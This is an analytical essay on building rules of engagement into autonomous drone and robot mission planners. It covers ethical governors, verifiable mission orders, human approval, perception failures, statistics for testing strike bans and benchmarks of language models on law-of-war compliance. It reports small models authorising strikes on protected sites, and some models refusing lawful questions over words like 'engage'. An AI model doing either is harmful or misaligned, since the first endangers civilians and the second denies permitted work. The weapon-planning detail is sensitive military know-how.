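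This is good evidence that weights are a poor way to imitate a ranking, but it doesn't show that commanders want a ranking. A plan counted as successful only if it was the best under the strict ranking, so a planner that made sensible trade-offs would have failed. The problems also involved finding routes for robots that already had destinations, which is simpler than deciding which vehicle should track, search or strike.

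A strict ranking can give too much weight to small differences in the top priority. Suppose a fifth plan, E, tracks 89% of the targets and destroys every hostile one, while using the same fuel as D. A strict ranking still picks D because it tracks one percentage point more. Few commanders who call something a "second priority" mean that any gain in the first, however small, should outweigh it. Designers can instead have the planner consider every plan within, say, five percentage points of the best achievable tracking score, then choose among those plans by fuel and destruction. Someone still has to choose the margin, but a commander can probably understand five points more easily than a weight of 0.05.

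As a next step for OPS-USERS, Clare and colleagues suggested ranking the goals or rating each one high, medium or low. Ranking with some slack seems to better suit orders that list first, second and third priorities.

A ranking can even express a ban if avoiding forbidden strikes comes first. The planner would then have to choose a plan without a forbidden strike, and one always exists because the armed drone can stay at base. A ranking differs from a set of hard constraints when two restrictions conflict. If one rule closes an area and another forbids losing sight of a target that has just entered it, a ranked planner will break whichever rule is lower in the list. A planner with hard constraints will find no valid plan and will have to refer the decision to a person, which seems preferable when the rules concern force.

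Rustagi and colleagues (2026) let the robots themselves work out which ranking applies. Their simulated underwater robots put protecting coral first in a coral zone and saving energy first in a strong current. To find out where they are, several robots take measurements together, for instance by forming a ring around a crevice. In a laboratory trial with five small robots, the system did all the planning for this in under six seconds, while other combinations of methods took 40 to 120 seconds.

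Armed forces could borrow part of this idea by having a commander write a ranking in advance for each foreseeable situation. Changing the rules would then mean choosing from a short menu. Letting the robots infer which situation they are in would be much riskier. The inference method assumes that the situation stays the same and that no observation ever rules out the true one, and an enemy would try to make both assumptions false. It would also let sensor data determine which ROE are in force, a decision that belongs to a commander.

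### Rules that link one task to another

Some rules govern combinations of tasks, which neither weights nor rankings of goals capture. For example, a force may require a second vehicle to watch the target during a strike, or a damage assessment afterwards. Whitten and colleagues name rules of engagement as the main source of such links between tasks in complex missions.

Choi, Whitten and How (2010), in *Decentralized task allocation for heterogeneous teams with cooperation constraints*, had already separated preferences from requirements. Their method adjusts the scores if cooperation between two vehicles is only a preference in the ROE, but eliminates tasks from the assignment to enforce cooperation if it is a requirement. This matches the distinction between priorities and restrictions.

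The 2011 paper covers more kinds of link. One task may depend on another, two tasks may depend on each other, or two tasks may exclude each other. Timing rules can make tasks start together, or make one begin before, after or during another. The main test case is a strike on a hostile target, made up of four possible tasks:

| Task | Needs | Timing | Cannot go with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | Position measurement | Arrive within 20 seconds of the measuring vehicle | Observation only |
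| Position measurement | Strike | Arrive within 20 seconds of the striking vehicle | Observation only |
| Damage assessment | Strike and position measurement | Begin at least 60 seconds after the strike ends | Observation only |
| Observation only | Nothing | Any time in the target's time window | The other three |

These rules cause trouble in an ordinary auction because a vehicle that bids for the strike cannot be sure another will bid for the measurement. Whitten and colleagues solved this with two bidding strategies. A vehicle may bid for the strike before it has a partner, but if none appears within a set number of rounds, it gives up the task. After a few failed attempts, it can bid again only once a partner has committed. No vehicle may bid for damage assessment until others have taken both the strike and the measurement.

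They compared this version with the original algorithm in a simulated area ten kilometres square, using three armed drones, five drones that could measure positions for them and eight that could only take pictures. They ran 80 trials for each number of targets, with half of the targets hostile and half unidentified. Both versions assigned about the same number of tasks. But as the number of targets increased, a growing share of the original algorithm's assignments broke the rules, for instance by sending an armed drone with no partner. All of the new version's assignments followed the rules.

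The comparison somewhat favours the new version, because only tasks that met the constraints earned points and the original algorithm could not represent most of those constraints. It still shows that an auction can avoid assigning two vehicles to the same task and yet produce a plan in which many of the tasks are useless or forbidden. The extra checking made the number of calculations grow roughly with the square of the number of targets, instead of in proportion to it, and the vehicles had to exchange more messages. With 16 vehicles and 30 targets, planning took up to 40 seconds on one computer. A newer machine would be faster, but 40 seconds is a large part of the three minutes that a speedboat needs to cross the port's two-mile zone.

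The algorithm can represent several of the settings in the port order. It records which vehicles may perform which tasks, and if the armed drone has a zero against every strike, it cannot bid for one. Unlike a zero weight, this is a real prohibition at the planning stage. The algorithm can also handle time limits. *Decentralized Planning for Complex Missions with Dynamic Communication Constraints* (Ponda, Redding and colleagues, 2010) added time windows, fuel costs and differences between vehicles. Drafters need to know that in the 2011 version a window limits when a task starts, not when it ends. The simulated strike takes two minutes, so if the port's authority to attack lapses at 06:00, a strike that starts at 05:59 would end after the authority had lapsed. The window would have to close at 05:58.

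Other rules are harder to express as planner constraints. Defenders could use the "before" constraint to require a radio call to the crew before any strike. But the port order depends on whether the crew answers, and the constraint covers only the timing of the call. A planner could satisfy it by scheduling the call and then the strike, even if the crew replied that they were fishing. A person or other software has to cancel the strike if the crew answers.

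Exclusions also leave the planner to choose between the excluded options. In the simulation, a strike excluded observation alone, and the auction chose between them by comparing bids. A strike was worth up to 100 points and an observation up to 10, so the strike would normally win if the vehicles for it were available. A commander who wanted to prioritize observation would have to change the scores or forbid the strike.

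### Orders that change during the mission

A planner scores plans under the rules currently in force. In the simulation, the ban on strikes lasted ten minutes, but the objective function gave no credit for preparing for its end. An operator who expected the change could create a loiter task to have the armed drone circle near a known hostile target. *MoRoCo* (2025), which plans for several operators with a few robots each, has the same limit because requests arrive one by one and the planner has no information about later ones.

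Planners can react quickly. *HULK* (2026), a planner for large robot teams, makes a new plan when the robots have finished more than half of their assigned tasks, when someone specifies a new mission, or when part of the team cannot carry out its share. *HECTOR* (2026) uses almost the same triggers and also responds when an operator modifies an existing mission. The operator can send the request by text, voice or template. The planner then replans every task that has not started, so a new priority can change most of the plan.

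*HECTOR*, however, does not interrupt tasks already under way. This is sensible for most work, because a robot that drops a half-finished job whenever priorities shift will get little done, but it is the wrong default for a ban on strikes. If the ban arrives while the armed drone is on its attack run, a planner built this way would let the strike continue, even though it is the one the commander most urgently needs to stop. The operator could still refuse to approve the launch, but only if they had read the message.

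*Onboard Mission Replanning for Adaptive Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) argues for putting fast planning software on the vehicles for missions with unexpected changes and little contact with the ground. A team that replans without the ground station can adapt when a vehicle fails or a new task appears, but if it doesn't receive a rule change, it may keep making efficient plans under the old rule.

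Many planners also avoid unnecessary changes to a plan. *Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction* (2025) keeps ongoing tasks fixed, as *HECTOR* does, and subtracts points from a new plan for every departure from the old one. On a building site, this prevents needless disruption. In the earlier example, the same penalty would keep a forbidden strike in the plan. Suppose the team is carrying out plan C when the ban arrives, and the operator sets the weight on destruction to 0. Plans A and C now tie at 0.86, so any penalty for changing the plan, however small, keeps C in place.

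The alert in OPS-USERS has a similar weakness, because it goes off only when a new plan scores at least 5% better than the current one. Under the simplified formula, plan A would score no better than plan C, so the operator would get no alert and would have to ask for a new plan. The planner can wait for a better plan before acting on a new priority, but it has to apply a ban at once and rule out the current plan even if no other plan scores higher.

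## Enforcing prohibitions and testing that they hold

A planner may keep proposing a forbidden strike because the rest of the plan scores well, or because the ban has not reached the vehicle, so something other than the score has to stop the attack. Designers can build a check into the machine between the weapon and the software that chooses actions, write the order in a form that software verifies before launch, or require a person to approve each weapon release. One system can use all three, since they act at different times.

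### A check between the controller and the weapon

In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology presented a prototype called the ethical governor, funded by the US Army Research Office. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits. Any lethal action that a robot's controller proposes has to pass through the governor before it reaches the hardware. If the action breaks a rule, the governor blocks it and reports the broken rule to the operator and the planning software.

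The governor stores each rule as a record with seven fields. The port's ban on attacks in the ferry lane might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Rules of engagement |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Ferry lane prohibition |
| Full description | Forces may not attack any vessel inside the ferry lane on the harbour chart |
| Classification | Other |
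| Logical form | TargetIdentified AND TargetWithinFerryLane |

The software acts mainly on the type, the active flag and the logical form. The descriptions are for people who want to know why it refused.

The design stores rules from the law of armed conflict in long-term memory and requires two-key permission to change them. It stores rules of engagement for a single mission in short-term memory. A temporary ban on strikes would be a short-term record that someone switches on when the ban starts and off when it ends. While the record is on, no gain elsewhere in the plan can outweigh the ban, a protection that a zero weight does not provide.

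When the controller proposes a lethal action, the governor works through five steps:

1. It converts sensor readings, information about the target and the mission's boundaries into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area".
2. It checks whether the identification is certain enough. The sensors supply a class, such as combatant, and a measure of certainty. People set the required level before the mission.
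3. It tests every active prohibition. If the conditions of any one are true, it withholds permission.
4. It tests the active obligations, which are rules that require force, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". If none applies, it withholds permission.
5. It looks for a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm within a limit. If it finds them, the attack goes ahead with that weapon from that point.

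The fourth step is unusual because ROE normally permit force without requiring it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that permission alone is inadequate for a machine, and that a specific obligation makes it clearer who authorised the force. The weapon then doesn't fire when the rules don't cover a situation. But an obligation removes the freedom to hold fire that an ordinary permission leaves a commander. Once an obligation applies and the harm is acceptable, the algorithm attacks. A force that wanted to keep the choice would have to add human approval at this point.

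For the fifth step, the governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It discards any release points that would violate a prohibition and estimates building damage and casualties for the rest. It then checks the least harmful point against a table that allows no collateral damage at military necessity level 1, low damage at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. If the harm is too great, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapons remain, it blocks the attack.

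The designers invented the table and the weapon data for the demonstration, so the particular values matter little. A more important flaw is that the search stops at the first weapon that gives an acceptable result, so it can miss a smaller weapon that would have done less harm. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, and choosing a smaller weapon is an obvious one. An engineer could fix this by making the software compare all the weapons before choosing one. It is much harder to decide that a target deserves a 2, or that two likely deaths count as "low". Those decisions contain most of the proportionality judgement, and a person has to make them before the software starts.

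### Two simulated attacks

Arkin's group ran the governor on a simulated fixed-wing drone with four missiles and two 500-pound bombs. They set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor. The targets had a military necessity of 2.

In the first scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside an area where the mission allowed attacks. The identification was good and the controller ordered an attack. The governor blocked the attack because it counted the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the landmark prohibition applied.

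In the second scenario, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out the attack as a whole, and the obligation to engage convoys applied. The governor discarded release points that would have damaged the hospital. It found a point from which one of the drone's bombs would hit the convoy and spare both buildings, although the blast might kill the people in the taxi. The table allowed low collateral damage at this level of necessity, so the governor permitted the attack. Camilla Cooper's stricter limit on civilian risk would probably have prohibited it.

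The demonstrations show that software can apply prohibitions, obligations and a harm limit in a fixed order, and that it can restrain a controller that has no built-in limits. They provide almost no evidence about how often the software would fail, because the designers wrote both scenarios and in both the drone had already identified the target correctly.

Engineers still build checks of this kind. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a rule layer that constrains a robot's actions without changing its planner, so people can change the rules without modifying the rest of the software. Its rule language can attach time limits to obligations, but the prototype does not yet enforce those limits. The port order would need that enforcement, because the drone has to return after ten minutes without contact.

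### Mission orders that software can verify

If the check happens only at the moment of firing, the drone may already be over the harbour with little fuel, and the defenders may be relying on a strike that the check will block. Brutzman and colleagues, at the US Naval Postgraduate School and the contractor Raytheon, therefore look for violations in the mission order before launch.

Their robots have three levels of control, modelled on a ship. The lowest carries out single commands, such as setting a rudder angle. The middle one runs routine tasks, such as searching an area. The top one decides which task comes next, as a captain would, and most of the ethical rules belong there. At this level, the mission is the team's chart of goals and constraints.

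The team writes the chart in a structured format called the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language. Software can translate it into several programming languages for the robot and into readable displays for the commander, so both work from the same order. Software can also translate the chart into a formal vocabulary of missions, goals, vehicles and constraints. The main statements in this vocabulary record that a vehicle can carry out a given goal, or that it can recognise when it is about to breach a given constraint.

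Reasoning software then checks that the assigned vehicles are capable of their goals and that no path through the chart has a vehicle violating a constraint. The software can also verify that at least one path might complete the mission, since an order that forbade everything would comply with every constraint.

At the port, drafters might assign the armed drone a strike but forbid it to fire if the boat's crew has answered the radio. If the drone has no radio that can receive the answer, nobody can truthfully state that it recognises this constraint, and the order should fail validation on the ground. The drafters could then add a step that asks the operator whether the crew has answered.

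This is much better than finding the gap during an attack, but the proof covers only the chart. A person enters "can recognise" as a yes or no, whereas a real sensor recognises most fishing boats but not all. The proof also leaves out the conditions that count as an imminent breach, which are set out in text and diagrams for the developers.

The logic language the team chose allows for missing facts. If a rule requires an observer for every strike and the order names none, the software may infer that an unnamed observer exists instead of returning the error message the drafters wanted. Brutzman and colleagues were exploring another checking language to avoid such inferences.

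They have built the command language, the translators, the formal vocabulary and a simulator for testing missions. They also draw on sea trials with two underwater vehicles, but those trials support the control method more than its use in an attack.

### Rules of engagement as signed clauses

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes turning ROE into signed legal instruments that a machine executes. The paper describes a general system for tying AI agents to the people legally responsible for them, and one part applies it to defence.

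Paragraphs of a mission plan would be paired with clauses written in code. Each clause states a condition, what the machine may or may not do, and what notice it must give. The officer who approves the plan signs it cryptographically, which fixes the text and records who approved it. Before each action, a component called the legal interlock checks the action against the clauses. It then allows the action, denies it, escalates it to a named person, or forwards it to a central server that holds information the vehicle lacks.

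On a drone, the most urgent clauses would run on a separate chip, so that they work without a radio link. In the proposal's example, a fictional search and rescue drone in the mountains, four clauses on the chip test each manoeuvre, and two more run on the server when the drone reconnects and sends back its records. A commander can revoke the drone's authority at any time, but the order takes effect only when it reaches the drone. Until then the drone keeps to the last version it received, and its authority lapses at limits set in the plan.

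Those limits matter greatly for a ban on strikes. If the clauses let a drone fire for ten minutes after losing contact, it could fire under authority that a commander had withdrawn in the first minute. The port order avoids this by forbidding fire as soon as contact fails.

A signature proves which rule was in force and who approved it. That would help an inquiry and make it harder for an enemy to insert a false rule, but it does not make the machine's information about the boat more accurate.

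This system is much further from use than the governor or the mission charts. A company has filed provisional patent applications for the chip. Blycha and colleagues have begun simulating how much harm AI agents cause with and without the architecture, but they have no results yet, and they leave autonomous weapons to a later paper. They describe their statements about preventing failures as design claims that still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks.

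### Approval and override by people

Weapon-release approval requires a person to decide on the particular target, and the four-vehicle simulation required it for each launch. Arkin and colleagues place most of the human decision before the mission. In their design, the operator must read every rule that obliges the machine to use force and tick a box to accept each one. The operator also confirms that their training is up to date and reads expert opinions on similar past missions. A final authorisation then commits the machine to the mission. The team built a prototype of this design in the same simulator as the governor.

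Accepting the rule "attack enemy convoys" in the morning means consenting to a type of attack before anyone knows whether the vehicles on the road that afternoon will be a convoy, or whether a school bus will have joined them. Accepting the rules before the mission establishes who is responsible for them, but only approval at launch can catch changes that happen in between.

Two-person approval would make careless consent less likely. Blycha and colleagues propose requiring both a commander and a legal officer to approve some kinds of attack through separate systems, so that one compromised component could not release the weapon. The second approval would use up part of the port's three minutes. They also point out that heavy review loads wear people down until they approve by reflex. Their design limits the rate of requests and records who approved each one, but they accept that it cannot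 make anyone think before approving.

People can also use their authority to remove a restraint. Arkin and colleagues would let a human, but never the robot, override a constraint after a warning and an explicit acceptance of responsibility. For the laws of war, they would consider this only in the face of an "imminent catastrophe", a standard taken from the philosopher Michael Walzer. It makes sense to let a commander with the right authority lift a policy restriction, but a legal override is much harder to defend because no commander has the authority to set aside the law. The governor's two memories offer a natural way to separate the two cases, by allowing overrides of the mission rules in short-term memory but not of the legal prohibitions in long-term memory.

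The order of the checks also matters. A machine check placed after the operator's approval could have blocked the forbidden strikes in the four-vehicle experiment if someone had entered the ban.

### The perception objection

A rule checker works only from statements about the harbour produced by other software. If those statements are wrong, it will apply the rules correctly to an inaccurate description of the harbour.

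Suppose medical staff have moved a clinic into a warehouse by the quay overnight. The map doesn't show the clinic, and the camera shows only a warehouse. The governor applies the prohibition on attacking near a medical facility only when its evidence shows that the target is near one. It has no such evidence here, so it treats the prohibition as satisfied, and the attack goes ahead and is logged as fully compliant.

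Requiring more certainty has limited value because the same software produces the certainty score. A threshold catches mistakes with low scores but lets confident ones through. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) explain why modern targeting systems are prone to confident mistakes. Performance can fall sharply outside training conditions, sometimes because of differences that a person would consider irrelevant. In one of their example scenarios, a model trained on forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Even varied training may not be enough if engineers then tune the system repeatedly against tests in one region. An enemy also has a strong reason to create unfamiliar conditions on purpose.

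Some terms in ROE make the problem worse because no sensor measures them. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists ten ROE for an AI system that runs security at a checkpoint. The first forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. Intent, like "threatening" in the port order, has to be inferred. A frightened father with a sick child may drive up as fast as a suicide bomber. The last rule requires defensive monitoring if intent is ambiguous, but at a real checkpoint intent may stay ambiguous until it is too late to stop an attack.

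The objection is much weaker against restrictions on place and time. A drone can usually determine its position and the time, so a rule such as "no strikes before 20:00" requires very little perception. A total ban on strikes is the easiest rule to enforce, since the software can block every launch without identifying the target.

### Arkin's reply

From the start, Arkin's group called accurate target discrimination a major assumption of their research and argued that it would ultimately be possible. They designed the governor to use target discrimination data once sensors could supply it. Until then, the robot may not attack a target that falls below the certainty threshold, but it can manoeuvre for a better look.

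Arkin and colleagues add that a robot does not need to claim self-defence. A soldier at the checkpoint who waits for certainty may die, and fear of this creates much of the pressure to shoot. A robot can let the car come closer, and if the car explodes, the army loses a robot rather than a soldier. On this view, a machine with imperfect sensors could still harm fewer civilians than a person would.

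That answer works well when the robot has only itself to protect, but at the port the defenders are protecting a ferry and a harbour full of people, and the speedboat gets closer every second they wait. It also doesn't help with the clinic in the warehouse, because the machine had registered no uncertainty to resolve. Drafters could help by requiring positive evidence that the area is clear before any attack, so that missing information would block it. Such evidence is often unavailable, however, so the rule would also block the drone from many lawful attacks.

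Later work approaches the dispute through testing. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose readiness levels that rate a particular weapon for a particular use. Their team includes Lockheed Martin engineers and is funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The team starts with a description of a mission, simulates many variants of it, and records how the weapon senses targets, interprets the context and decides whether to engage. The rating combines the mission's difficulty, the weapon's capability and its behaviour in simulation.

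A score of 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher scores mean improvement over that minimum. Letters can mark abilities beyond what the law requires, such as taking extra care to reduce civilian casualties. Arkin and colleagues illustrate the method with the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi, the same case used for the governor in 2009. They report no results.

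The proposal improves on the original assumption because it requires perception to be measured for each use, rather than assumed to work in general. A weapon might earn a high rating against warships at sea and a 0 in a fishing harbour. But simulated boats are easier to recognise than real ones if the simulator leaves out spray, glare and enemies in disguise. A rare forbidden strike could also barely change an overall rating if most runs go well, so testers should report the number of violations separately.

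### Testing whether a ban holds

Testing starts with legal review. Additional Protocol I requires its member states to review the legality of new weapons before using them, and Blycha and colleagues accept that their signed clauses would not remove this duty. Lawyers cannot review every future set of ROE in advance, but they can require evidence that the weapon obeys area limits, time limits and a total ban. If engineers later retrain the targeting software, lawyers should review the weapon again because the earlier review covered a different system.

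Engineers can test the logic of a rule checker almost completely. If its decision depends on ten true-or-false statements, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and a computer can try them all. Twenty statements give about a million, which is still easy. Nobody can list every possible view of a harbour, so testers have to run the perception system on a sample of views and estimate how often it fails.

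Suppose a team runs 300 independent trials in which the system could carry out a forbidden strike, and it never does. If the true violation rate were *p*, the chance of 300 clean trials would be (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a system commits no violations in 300 trials, the trials show with 95% confidence only that its violation rate is below about 1%. A rate just under that would still mean nearly ten forbidden strikes in every 1,000 opportunities. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives the approximate upper bound, so bounding the rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. A single violation in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

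The bound depends heavily on the trials being independent. If the 300 trials are 30 situations with ten near-identical runs of each, and the runs in a group always turn out the same way, the team has only 30 independent trials and a bound of about 10%. Trials in which no forbidden target appeared don't count. The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If just 20 of the trials involved fishing boats at dusk, the bound for that case is about 14%. There is no bound for fog if nobody tested in it.

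Testers can run thousands of simulations cheaply and use them to search for situations that cause failures. Field trials with real sensors, decoy boats and inert weapons are slower, but they show whether the simulator was realistic. Both should include the operator and the delivery of new rules, since a ban can fail because nobody read the message. Both should also include attacks that the rules permit, because a drone that never fires would pass every test of a ban.

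Logs extend the testing into operations. To judge a strike, an investigator needs to know which rule was in force at that second, when it reached the vehicle, what evidence the software used, what the check returned and who approved the strike. The log should also record blocked attempts, because a planner that proposes forbidden strikes every day depends heavily on the final check. The log of the clinic attack would show nothing wrong, and only a separate source, such as a survey of the site, could reveal the error.

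### Language models under stated rules

Armed forces are exploring language models for planning and advice, and several tests from 2025 and 2026 examine whether the models follow military rules. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 three-option multiple-choice questions from American documents on the law of war, ROE and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81% to 95%. Some models refused a few lawful questions, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their safety filters. The test measures knowledge of the rules and, as Johns and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out long plans, uncertain sensors and deception, so a high score is no evidence that a model is ready to act alone.

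Refusing an openly criminal request is easier still. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who sent eight models 322 requests for help with violations such as targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests. An operator who has missed a message, by contrast, will ask for something that sounds ordinary, such as a strike on a hostile boat, and the model would have to detect that a current rule forbids it.

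Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, come closer to this by hiding the legal problem inside a tactical one. They gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945 and asked for a course of action. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law of armed conflict in 92% of the decisions where a legal constraint applied. The worst, a small model that runs on a laptop, complied in 31%. Compressing that model further, as a drone's limited hardware might require, cut its compliance to 7.5%. The small models often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protected them.

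Models that identified more of the legal constraints also complied more often, and Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to recognise a constraint. This resembles the perception objection, but with text instead of images. The link could also reflect general ability, since only nine models were tested and the strongest did better at everything. The three models that judged the responses were also being tested, which weakens the scoring, although they had to follow checklists from military lawyers. The tests took place in January and February 2026, and the leading companies have since released stronger models.

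WARBENCH tests compliance with the law rather than with ROE, which can be much stricter. The checkpoint system in *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* is a closer match. Software retrieves the relevant rules for the model, and a second language model checks the first one's decisions against them. The second model can catch a rule the first one missed, but if both receive the same mistaken sensor report, they will probably make the same mistake. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) is also useful because it has models choose a series of actions in a changing situation, where one decision affects the next.

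Developers can also put an ordinary rule checker between a language model and the equipment. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes checkers that block a forbidden action when the model's output becomes a command to other software. It also describes contracts that set a minimum probability that a model will comply. Testers could use the same arithmetic as for the 300 trials to assess whether a model meets that minimum. According to the paper, such tests still cover only a narrow range of operating conditions.

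Neither ARMOR nor WARBENCH introduces a new rule partway through a scenario. A test for the port would give a model a working launch command, ban strikes in one message, lift the ban in a later one, and count the launches made while the ban was in force.

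## How operators pass new rules to the planner

When headquarters bans strikes partway through a mission in OPS-USERS, the ban reaches the operator as a chat message. The operator has to turn it into a new plan, and until then the armed drone may be flying towards a target. The delay and the risk of error depend on the operator, the communications and the software's controls.

### From the message to the vehicles

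Suppose the port's headquarters writes: "No strikes until further notice. Search the north bay first." The message combines a restriction with a priority. Five things have to happen before the vehicles follow both:

| Step | Possible delay | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | The link is down | The message gets lost, or arrives after a later one |
| The operator reads and interprets it | The operator is busy labelling a target | The operator misses it, or thinks the ban covers only new targets |
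| The operator changes a setting or adds a task | The right control is hard to find | The operator adds the search but leaves strikes switched on |
| The operator compares plans and accepts one | Checking the proposal takes time | The operator accepts a plan with a strike in it, or cancels and so keeps the old plan |
| The vehicles reassign the work | The vehicles have to exchange bids | A vehicle out of contact keeps working through its old list |

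The software causes very little of the delay. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues report that OPS-USERS could plan ten tasks for four vehicles in under a second, and that the planners on board the vehicles ran once a second. In an invented example, the operator takes 15 seconds to notice the message, ten to interpret it, eight to change the settings and ten to compare plans, and the vehicles take another two. The total is 45 seconds, in which a 40-knot speedboat travels half a nautical mile. If these times are roughly right, a louder alert would save more time than a faster planner.

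Crandall, Cummings and Nehme name several of these delays in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*. Switching time is how long the operator takes to decide which vehicle to deal with next, and interaction time is how long dealing with it takes. Wait time is how long a vehicle performs poorly before it gets attention. Their model assumes that the operator handles vehicles one at a time. A rule change is especially hard on such an operator because it can make every vehicle's plan out of date at once. If each vehicle takes 20 seconds, the fourth follows the old rule for a minute before the operator starts on it. In OPS-USERS, one change to the group's task list covers all four vehicles.

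The operator can refuse launches in the meantime, but the vehicles will search the north bay first only when a new plan reaches them.

Reassigning the work is probably less reliable outdoors than in the simulation, where the planner did not account for vehicle faults. In *Mixed-Initiative Strategies for Real-time Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Macbeth and Cummings describe outdoor flight tests in which vehicle failures and an uncertain environment affected the system.

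### Accepting plans and asking "what if"

The simplest control lets the operator accept or reject a plan. It is quick and needs little training, but a rejection does not give the planner a reason, so an operator who rejects a plan because it includes a strike may get another plan with the same strike.

OPS-USERS displays the current plan, the planner's proposal and the operator's working version as three shapes filled with colour. The upper half of each shape shows how much area the vehicles would search, and the lower half shows what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks the plan includes. The fullest shape is supposed to represent the best plan, so the operator can compare the plans at a glance. This could mislead the operator if a forbidden strike is still on the task list, because a plan that includes the strike will look fuller than one that leaves it out.

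The operator can also make a "what if" request by dragging an unassigned task into the working plan. The planner tries to fit the task in and redraws the shape. If there isn't enough time or fuel, or if more important tasks conflict with it, the planner removes it. Operators can therefore see how a change would affect the plan before they commit to it. This works well for an instruction about a particular place, such as searching the north bay, but it is a slow way to apply a rule that covers every strike.

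Other planners let the operator relax constraints. Clare describes a scheduler that Howe and colleagues built for the US Air Force's satellite control network. When no schedule could meet every constraint, it recommended schedules that broke a few, and the user chose among them. That is sensible for sharing out time on a satellite antenna, but a planner for armed drones would have to exclude the ROE from the constraints an operator can relax.

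### Prepared plays

A play is a template for a common group task, which the operator selects much as a coach calls a play in American football. Miller and colleagues developed such a system, Playbook, for semi-autonomous vehicles. *Mixed-Initiative Control of Autonomous Unmanned Units Under Uncertainty* (Thrun, Gordon and colleagues, 2006) gives an example from a DARPA programme that aimed to put one person in charge of many drones. In this play, four vehicles travel in formation to a point near the target, then spread out and approach it from several angles.

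A play replaces a long series of commands with one, and a force can rehearse it and have lawyers check it beforehand. Clare accepts that Playbook worked in an experiment but argues that ready-made plays may be too limiting for a complex mission that keeps changing. This is a good argument against relying on plays alone. Thrun's team also let users add constraints during a mission, and the planner took these into account when it replanned.

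The need to stop strikes, however, is easy to foresee. A "cease strikes" play could block launches, delete the strike tasks and send the armed drone to circle at a safe distance. The operator would press one button instead of changing settings and comparing plans.

### Adjustable weights

OPS-USERS let operators switch goals only on or off, but some earlier planners had finer controls.

In a study by Forest and colleagues, which Clare summarises, six people planned missions for several drones using different interfaces. Some interfaces had sliders for the weights on five factors: target value, risk, distance, mission time and the share of available missiles used. The instructions encouraged participants to maximise target value and minimise time. An interface without adjustable weights produced the best plans by those two measures. Yet participants gave their highest ratings to the interface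 that gave them the most control, found the sliders intuitive and trusted the resulting plans more.

The participants said afterwards that they had also considered other factors, including how much risk they would tolerate, so the scores may understate the quality of their plans. But if a commander has ordered a force to put speed first, an operator who quietly puts safety first is not following the order, however sensible the choice. Sliders make it easier to depart from an order in this way. The study was also very small, and participants had up to 15 minutes to plan before the mission began, so it provides little evidence about rules that change in flight.

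Bruni and Cummings tested a related idea for planning Tomahawk missile strikes. Users ranked the criteria, and the software adjusted the weights to match. The plans were no better than those from a more manual method, but they took significantly fewer mental steps to produce. That would matter to an operator who is also labelling targets and answering messages, although this planning task wasn't urgent either.

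### Where human guidance helped

Participants in an early OPS-USERS experiment could not change the planner's goals. The software prompted them to review a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Clare reports that frequent replanning raised workload and lowered performance. The planner frustrated about 35% of participants, and one complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do".

Cummings and colleagues analysed what appears to be the same experiment, so their results are not independent evidence. Only nine of the 31 participants followed the instruction to review plans when prompted. The researchers compared these nine, who had also performed best, with a single operator who played a perfectly obedient role for 27 missions, accepting every plan and never adding a search task. The nine changed about 30% of the plans.

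| Measure | Result with human guidance, compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and over 20% more at every prompting interval |
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Tracking known targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

People helped with searching partly because the planner looked only four waypoints ahead. It could miss a promising area on the far side of the map, but a person could send a vehicle there. Tracking depends on fast calculation, and the planner already tracked targets 79% to 99% of the time. Destroying a target followed a fixed procedure, in which the armed drone shadowed the target until it received permission.

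The 50% figure is close to a best case because it compares the best participants with someone who was deliberately passive. But the result for destroyed targets understates what people contribute, because an operator who correctly refuses a forbidden strike adds nothing to the count.

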